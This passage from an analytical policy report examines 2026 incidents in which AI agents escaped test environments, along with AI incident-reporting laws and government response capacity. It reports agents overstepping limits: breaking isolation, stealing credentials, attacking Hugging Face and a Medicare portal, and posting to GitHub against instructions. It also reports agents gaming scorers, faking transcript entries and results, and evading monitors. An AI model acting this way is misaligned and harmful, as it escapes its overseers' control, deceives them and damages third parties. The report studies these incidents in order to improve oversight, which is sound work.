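On the most natural reading of the scale, Level 3 was the lowest level consistent with IST's mapping. The words "and/or" link the Level 3 criteria, so two indicators are enough. Level 4 lists three indicators together with widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, but the scale doesn't specify whether an incident must meet every criterion or just one. If it must meet them all, the AISI case falls short of Level 4, because it was neither widespread nor harmful, but that wouldn't justify Level 2.

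The Hugging Face attack arguably qualifies for Level 4 on other grounds, because that level also covers systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. Agents that took over an internal software store and faked entries in their own transcripts come close to fitting this description. METR's evidence of faked results, which IST did not yet have, might also justify adding deception to the two indicators IST found in the attack.

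IST reasonably treats these incidents as production incidents, since the agents reached real systems and real people. There is even a case for Level 1, which covers indications seen only in research or controlled evaluations, because all of the incidents began in evaluations. IST says that incidents reach Level 2 when they move into production and converge on the same indicator, but under the published scale, isolated production incidents are enough. Convergence is an alternative way for research findings to reach that level.

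Older incidents raise the same difficulty. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss Replit's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database alongside a test in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it, and they see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this pattern of behaviour. If three indicators in one case were enough, the Replit deletion would have put the world at Level 4 in July 2025, seven months before the scale existed. Their mapping is doubtful, because it assumes that Replit's agent lied about recovering the data, when it may have been mistaken. The 698 incidents collected from X could also count as a consistent pattern in real use, which would meet another criterion for Level 3.

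IST could remove some of this ambiguity by stating which criteria are alternatives and when an evaluation counts as production. It could then have two teams rate the same incidents separately and measure how often they agree, as MIT did with its ratings of harm. Until then, a description of an incident is more informative than its level.

Better wording would fix only part of the problem, because the levels combine how common incidents are, how sophisticated the behaviour is and how much harm it does. It is not obvious whether a single ingenious deception that harms nobody should rank above or below a thousand clumsy mistakes that cost millions. Britain's terrorism threat levels, which IST used as one of its models, rank only the likelihood of an attack, and officials lower them when the threat recedes. IST's scale mainly records what has happened and has no rule for lowering the level after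 developers fix a fault.

This matters if governments attach consequences to the levels. Verma writes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* that the levels should help policymakers identify when to pause, take stock and intervene. A law that required intervention at Level 3 would invite a dispute over whether the summer's incidents had reached that level.

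### Loss of control, a faulty test or poor security

An investigator behind METR's report, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Much supports this reading. The agents escaped their isolation, coordinated for days, knew that they were exceeding their task and told no human. OpenAI did not discover what they were doing until 11 days after they regained internet access.

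The incidents showed a serious failure to notice what agents were doing, but people could still constrain them. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the activity. When the agents' stolen credentials stopped working, the agents METR quotes mostly noted this, told the others or decided to wait.

OpenAI says agents went on to compromise more of its infrastructure between July 13 and 19. How they behaved after losing access to Hugging Face would be some of the best evidence about whether they try to hold on to power for its own sake, but METR's agreement with OpenAI covered events only up to July 13.

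A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were pursuing a good score and the test was badly made. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period and found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". IST also thinks that the agents in all three sets of tests were focused on completing their tasks rather than on any broader goal.

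The figure of 97 should be treated with caution because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives and did not have time to check the results closely. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The categories also overlap, with 66 of the 100 agents classified as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Simply pursuing a high score does not explain why some agents on the message board risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain this behavior.

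Impossible hacking tasks and missing filters cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents did similar things during other work. The agent that attacked the software store on May 8 was filling in a spreadsheet. In another case that IST describes, an internal OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment so that it could submit work publicly on GitHub, although its instructions said to post results only on Slack. These cases show that agents doing ordinary jobs can behave this way, but not how often they do.

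A narrow motive is not very reassuring either. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score does the same damage as one that breaks in out of ambition, at least until it gets the score. The motive matters more after that, because an agent that was only trying to pass the test has no reason to resist shutdown.

Other critics put most of the blame on OpenAI's security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The June 27 alert is the clearest example, since staff correctly identified the source but let the test continue. If they had stopped the test and investigated the message board, the July attack might not have happened.

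But poor security explains why the agents succeeded better than it explains why they tried. According to IST, OpenAI said in its first disclosure that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the test environment and given up. Since the weakness was already there, something must have changed in the newer models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

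No single explanation fits all three sets of incidents. Faulty conditions explain most of what happened at Anthropic, where the instructions told Claude that nothing was real. The Hugging Face attack required both weak security and unusually persistent agents. In AISI's tests, the agent could reach the maintainer without any barrier failing, because the testers had allowed internet access. Weak security therefore explains little about the fake identities, and IST is probably right that this case is the most worrying, though it did the least damage.

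### What would separate the explanations

Developers could test these explanations by changing one condition at a time. They could remove the impossible tasks from ExploitGym, or let agents report impossible tasks without losing marks. If the faulty test was the main cause, attacks on outside systems should nearly disappear. If agents with solvable tasks still broke out, the cause would go beyond the faulty test.

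In a second experiment, researchers could tell agents partway through that they had already passed. Agents pursuing only the score should then stop and give up any access they had gained. Keeping that access, hiding it from staff or resisting its withdrawal would be much stronger evidence of an early loss of control. One observation from July weakly suggests that the agents were pursuing only the score. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no connection to its test. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

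Developers should count attempts as well as successful escapes to judge how much security contributed. Better isolation would reduce escapes even if the agents behaved the same way. Fewer attempts would be a sign that the agents had changed, unless they had learned to make their attempts harder to detect.

The most useful comparison would be between OpenAI's research model and a similar model trained without access to the message board or the internet. OpenAI says its research model trained during the period when agents could reach both. If training rewarded agents for getting results that way, the failures in May were a partial cause of the July attack as well as a warning of it. OpenAI could test this by running the same evaluation on the second model.

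According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations, ideally by independent researchers, into the motives behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own investigation did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

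## Whether reporting systems would pass the warning on

Two weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. A warning can stop an accident only if somebody records it, recognises what it means and tells a body with the power to act. Detection and reporting are therefore the first governance dependency, meaning an institutional capacity that must fail for a path to lead to catastrophe. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws that impose reporting duties on AI developers, but most of these duties begin only after serious harm.

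### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in hiring and in medical devices. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where it occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to one of these results:

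- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The other duty falls on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the reporting template for these models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach is not one of the four results in the act's definition of a serious incident.

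California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, as AGORA's copy of the Californian act and the New York State Senate bill show. It is any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as the acts define it, materialises and causes harm.
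- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone comes to harm. If an agent took over a hospital's computers and staff removed it before any patient came to harm, the developer would not have to report the near miss in either state unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

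| Duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Do not count | Article 73's starting date has passed, but the main high-risk duties start later |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days in the template, depending on the harm | Do not count in general, though the template adds serious cybersecurity breaches | In force |
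| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Count only under the deception clause | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Count only under the deception clause | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before those dates. The act also required the European Commission to issue guidance on the article by August 2025, but the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on a draft until that November.

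The EU has begun enforcing its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, some of them about how developers monitor models already on the market. New York is still preparing to enforce its own law. The state opened a registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York's fines for failing to report can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

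Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the developer must still send the 72-hour report.

The deadlines limit only how long a developer can wait to report an incident after noticing it. OpenAI did not detect July's suspicious activity until the 19th, so a 72-hour deadline would not have expired until July 22. New York's wording is stricter than California's in one respect. Its clock also starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion.

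Reports are not shared widely once they are received. Both states exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries. If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, the reporting provisions do not require the developer to tell that organisation.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Californian act did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the act, called this a mistake. The act's wording mostly supports Pho's report. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception clause could apply. It arguably did, because the agents got round OpenAI's controls and faked some results in a test of hacking rather than of deception. OpenAI could reply that the deception was mainly aimed at a scorer,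 and that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The position in Europe is more favourable to reporting, though less certain than it should be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But a Commission spokesperson later told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, called "RubyGems" after a library of software packages. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

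An informal briefing can reach a regulator faster than a form, but the company decides what to mention, and officials can't easily compare one briefing with the next.

Australia learned of another incident 84 days after it happened, if the reported dates are right. An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. OpenAI reportedly became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. By those dates, OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice the access and then 10 to 40 days to report it. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay.

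Probably none of the AI reporting laws required OpenAI to tell Australia. New York's was not in force. California's would have required a report only if the access had injured someone or met the deception clause, and that report would have gone to Californian officials. Reports under the EU's rules go to European authorities. Australia's privacy law requires notice of serious data breaches, but the organisation that holds the personal information must give it. That would normally be the agency running the portal, which could not report a breach it did not know about.

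OpenAI has since asked California to widen its act. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the longer part of the Medicare delay. The proposal would help future victims more if it also set a deadline for notifying them.

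### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Legal texts can look complete and still miss the incidents that matter. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, therefore wrote a set of criteria, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in other industries, and tried it on ten cases. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Causation: did AI help to cause the incident?
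2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
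5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Spread: does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident expose a fault that other systems or countries share?

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response. "Alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

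In one case, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without consent. At the peak it produced about 6,700 an hour. An assessor can't tell whether any particular image would have existed without AI, but Grok's contribution to the total is clear. No exclusion or condition for immediate escalation applies. The assessor then groups the images under the pattern criterion because they all came from the same feature. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together rate 4 or 5. Since the images also spread across borders, the outcome is "escalate".

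The table gives all ten results.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Combined severity |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Combined severity |
| Agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Not severe enough to escalate |
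| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No confirmation that AI was involved |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn of a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Fake news campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Russian-linked websites that plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

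Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria work well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, and less well for slow or narrowly averted harm. Some of the successes depended on judgement beyond what the criteria specify. When they scored the Grok images against numerical descriptions of each kind of harm, the images scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. Applied strictly, it might not have escalated this case or the one involving psychological harm. It is also unclear which condition for immediate escalation covers hackers' misuse of a coding tool.

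The same researchers wrote the framework, chose the incidents and scored them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The last two Russian cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent. In a stronger test, several teams that had no part in writing the criteria would score a random sample of incidents. This would also show how often the framework escalates trivial events, which cannot be judged from ten mostly serious cases.

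All ten cases were already public, so the test starts after someone has detected the problem. The school shooting illustrates this limitation. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the attacker's violent conversations, but the company did not alert the authorities. The framework excludes this unshared warning at the first criterion because AI was a possible source of the warning, not a cause of the shooting.

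### Why existing rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace the difficulties to three layers. The first is data, because people can't report incidents they can't see. The second is definitions, which determine what counts as an incident and how to rate the harm. The third is triggers, such as a casualty threshold, which can work only if the first two layers do. For example, a regulator with no agreed way to rate emotional dependence on a chatbot can't apply a threshold for it.

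Better data sharing between AI companies would fill only some of the gaps. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and the companies' own records would not have revealed the pattern. Automatic monitoring misses even many ordinary faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered faults in commercial services, so the share for dangerous behaviour could be quite different.

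From the laws and the ten cases, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents:

- The rules wait for confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier.
- They assess each incident alone, so many small harms with one cause never reach a threshold.
- They set legal tests that developers can't apply to their own data, such as whether a model has infringed any EU law that protects fundamental rights.
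- They expect a distinct event, although some harms continue for months without one.

Gomez and colleagues' strongest objection is to waiting for harm before requiring a report. A developer may see its model give someone detailed help with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The World Health Organization avoids this problem with smallpox by requiring countries to report even a single case immediately. Gomez and colleagues quote a version of California's act in which property damage can make a theft of model weights reportable, but the enacted text requires death or bodily injury, which strengthens their objection.

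Their complaint about high thresholds is less fair to California. They give the example of a breach that causes psychological harm to users but falls short of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The act would not cover this breach unless its deception clause applied. But the threshold applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk, and the act covers even a single injury if it results from loss of control.

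### Near misses and repeated small incidents

Aviation shows why collecting reports of near misses is worthwhile. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

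The US regulator responded by setting up the voluntary reporting system that Tamuz discusses, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. In return, the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. According to Gomez and colleagues, international aviation rules also require investigations of near misses, on the principle that their purpose is not to assign blame.

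No binding AI rule imposes a general duty to report near misses. Such a duty would cover cases like Moltbook, where security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million digital keys that give software access to other services. The known harm was modest, but a criminal could have found the same database.

Copying the aviation system would not be simple. Removing an airline's name from a report hides it among many others, but so few companies develop frontier models that most readers could guess which one had the incident. Individual engineers may be easier to protect. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's existing anonymous channel for people who work with AI providers, which lets officials ask follow-up questions. But the channel is meant to uncover violations,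 and an engineer who saw a near miss might not consider it a violation.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer failures, and to count small incidents that share a cause as one major incident in some cases. Gomez and colleagues list some of the thresholds for a major incident, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a cost above €100,000. Firms must combine smaller incidents if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria.

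Suppose a faulty coding agent deletes the records of 4,000 clients at each of 30 companies. No company would reach a threshold of 100,000 clients, but the total would be 120,000. DORA's rule applies within one firm, so an AI version would have to require either the agent's developer to add up the cases or all 30 companies to report to one regulator. Somebody would also have to recognise the shared cause, which is hard because the companies may not know which model is inside the product they bought.

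### Harms without a single event

Gomez and colleagues call harms with no obvious beginning "standing conditions", and their main example is the psychological effect of chatbots. They say that OpenAI found risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people. But the figures OpenAI announced in October 2025 were 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania and a separate 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning. Such mistakes are easy to make while companies choose their own categories.

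A rule that required a report whenever such harm existed would produce reports every day, and regulators would learn nothing new from them. Gomez and colleagues instead propose tolerance-based monitoring. Banks, for example, accept that some fraud will always occur, measure their usual losses and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. For AI, the reportable event would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

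Under one proposal, developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, developers would measure them continuously, and someone would then set a normal level and a limit. Suppose a warning sign normally appears in 7 of every 10,000 weekly users, and the limit is 8. If a new version of a chatbot raised the rate to 9, the developer would have to report it. With 800 million weekly users, that rise would mean 160,000 more people showing the sign each week, even if no single conversation looked like an incident.

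With so many users, chance would hardly affect the rate, but the rate could still rise if the developer changed the software that detects the signs, or if more people who were already unwell started using the product. Neither would mean that the chatbot is doing more harm. Even the original rate does not measure harm caused by AI, since some of these people would have had the same symptoms anyway. A report should therefore lead to an investigation rather than be treated as proof.

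The choice of normal level also matters. If a developer reset it every year and the limit were a 15% rise, a harm that grew by 10% a year would nearly double in seven years without triggering a report. Gomez and colleagues also want developers to report sustained increases, which would help, but a fixed starting level would be simpler. They warn that without common definitions each developer will set its own. There is little data for making a better choice, because companies have so far published occasional studies rather than continuous figures.

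This reporting method best suits the accumulative pathway. It would show that a harm was growing, but not whether people were recovering from it.

### The cost of wider reporting

Sidhu and colleagues report a disagreement about how much developers should have to disclose. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial alone may be serious in total. But each report takes time to write and to read, especially if officials review it by hand. Companies have the same problem internally, where staff who get too many alerts may start to dismiss them.

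An invented example suggests that regulators could manage the workload. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a year, 20 of them important. (NASA's system handles roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year.) The agency's screening catches 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other reports. Staff would have to read about 517 reports a year, or ten a week, and about one in 29 would be important. The two missed reports are a greater worry, so the agency should regularly check a sample of the reports it set aside.

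False alarms do more harm when a report triggers an emergency response. Regulators could reserve urgent notices for a short list of dangerous events, as the World Health Organization does, and collect everything else through a slower channel. Existing laws allow for uncertainty. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report, and developers in California and New York can amend theirs.

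Developers' reluctance to report is harder to overcome, because a report can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a bad headline, and the developer is often the only one who knows there is anything to report. Gomez and colleagues see this as the main argument for making reports compulsory. Keeping reports confidential gives companies some of the protection they need, but too much secrecy would repeat the situation at United Airlines, where the people who most needed the warning worked for another company. A regulator could send other developers a description of the fault that leaves out the company's name and the details an attacker would need. They might still guess the company, but they could fix the fault in their own systems.

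A duty to report incidents also gives developers a reason not to look for them. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring has fewer deadlines to meet and may seem safer than a careful rival because it files fewer reports. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would reduce this incentive. Regulators could reduce it further by inspecting a random sample of each developer's internal alerts and checking what staff did about them.

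## Whether institutions would act in time, and learn

A regulator can receive a clear warning and still do too little about it. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but instead it told pilots how to handle the fault and allowed flights to continue while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

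To act on a warning about AI, institutions would need five things: authority to intervene, technical means to contain the system, a rehearsed plan, coordination across borders, and the ability to recover. Like detection and reporting, each depends on governance.

### Who could act on a warning

| Capacity | EU | US | UK | Path that requires it to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to intervene | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Its only publicly known step so far is to request information | No federal agency has a general power to stop a model | No power specific to AI. Ministers have general emergency powers that they did not use even in the pandemic | A developer under competitive pressure carries on after a clear warning |
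| Technical containment | Mostly developers and cloud companies, which used it in July 2026 | The same | The same | Loss of control |
| Rehearsed plan | A plan for cyber crises, which member states practise | A plan for cyber incidents, and simulated AI crises run by researchers | The Cobra emergency committee, which has handled many other crises | Tightly coupled systems fail faster than officials can improvise |
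| Coordination across borders | Crisis networks among member states | The same alliances as Britain, and a new channel with China that has no known use | Alliances, and links between AI safety institutes | One country mistakes another's AI failure for an attack |
| Recovery | Member states, with EU help, used after many disasters | Companies, states and the federal emergency agency, used after many disasters | Companies, local responders and ministers, used after many disasters | Accumulated damage, or a shock too large to absorb |

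The Commission has the clearest legal authority. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But taking a model off the market does little if its developer uses it only internally, as with the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

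In the United States, President Joe Biden issued an order in 2023 that used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 categories of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about their feasibility. The specialists answered in early 2025, before the agent incidents.

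The authority to order a shutdown is useful only if somebody can carry it out. OpenAI could deactivate its research model because it ran on computers the company controlled. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He recommends preparing for the impossible cases by investing now in resilience, so that an uncontrolled system would have less to attack. A theft of model weights could move an incident from the first group to the second, because nobody can switch off copies they can't find. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, includes protecting weights among its recommendations to governments.

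Officials would have little time to devise a plan during an emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rates thirteen government capabilities and concludes that officials could not improvise twelve of them, including containment. It also faults earlier studies, including RAND's, for each covering only one class of threat. That criticism is a little unfair to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examined the US federal government's readiness for three scenarios, including loss of control.

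*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises help only if somebody then fixes the problems they expose. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. According to the National Audit Office, by June 2020, when COVID-19 had already arrived, the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons.

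China has gone further than many countries in its written plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing shows that officials have considered the risk, but it is weak evidence that they could handle an incident.

Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends adapting existing arrangements for coordination. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, could extend its crisis procedures to financial shocks involving AI, and a United Nations office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders. Neither step would require a new treaty. Both would help more with accidents that every government wants to stop than with incidents in which one government suspects another.

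Recovery is the capacity governments have used most, because it depends less on what caused the damage. When a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the company's suppliers. The same support would have worked if an AI agent had carried out the attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) says damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of economic life and wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

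### What companies and governments did in 2026

The agent incidents tested several of these capacities. Companies took the fastest and most costly steps, and nearly all of those steps were voluntary.

| Measure | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Binding | In use for information requests. No publicly known order to restrict a model |
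| Biden's order on safety tests | Binding | Reversed in January 2025, before the incidents |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Voluntary | Both ended |
| Anthropic's pause in some tests and training | Voluntary | Temporary. Anthropic described it as lasting several weeks |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | First deadlines on December 31 |
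| US–China incident channel | Political agreement | Agreed in September, with the details still unclear in November |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Spoken | In no written statement |

On August 18, about a month after discovering the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments. In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models altogether, on the same day as the escape according to the company's dates. This much faster response is some evidence that OpenAI had learned from what happened in July.

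The second pause also showed how much remained to fix. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That assurance is narrow, because agents capable of finding unknown software flaws may be able to exploit a more difficult route.

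The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. There is therefore good evidence that its earlier defences failed, and the public has to rely on the company's own claim that the overhaul worked.

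Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before any known harm from the model. It was costly for a company with many competitors, and it is the best example from 2026 of a developer acting early on a warning. But the decision depended entirely on OpenAI's own judgement, and OpenAI could reverse it without asking anyone.

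Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. On December 3 the government and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31 each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should announce a process to keep its models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.

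The promised controls address what went wrong in July, and outsiders can check whether the companies meet the fixed date. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord has no legal penalty for missing a deadline. Meeting the early deadlines would show only that the companies have set up the teams and procedures. No auditor has yet had the chance to delay a profitable model, which would be a harder test.

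The United States and China agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that they disagreed about what to call its subject, with the White House using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Beijing kept "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

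The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the best reason for a channel between the two governments. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The article also quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. The second question matters in practice. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had been linked by telephone since 2008.

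Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

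### How small failures could prevent large ones

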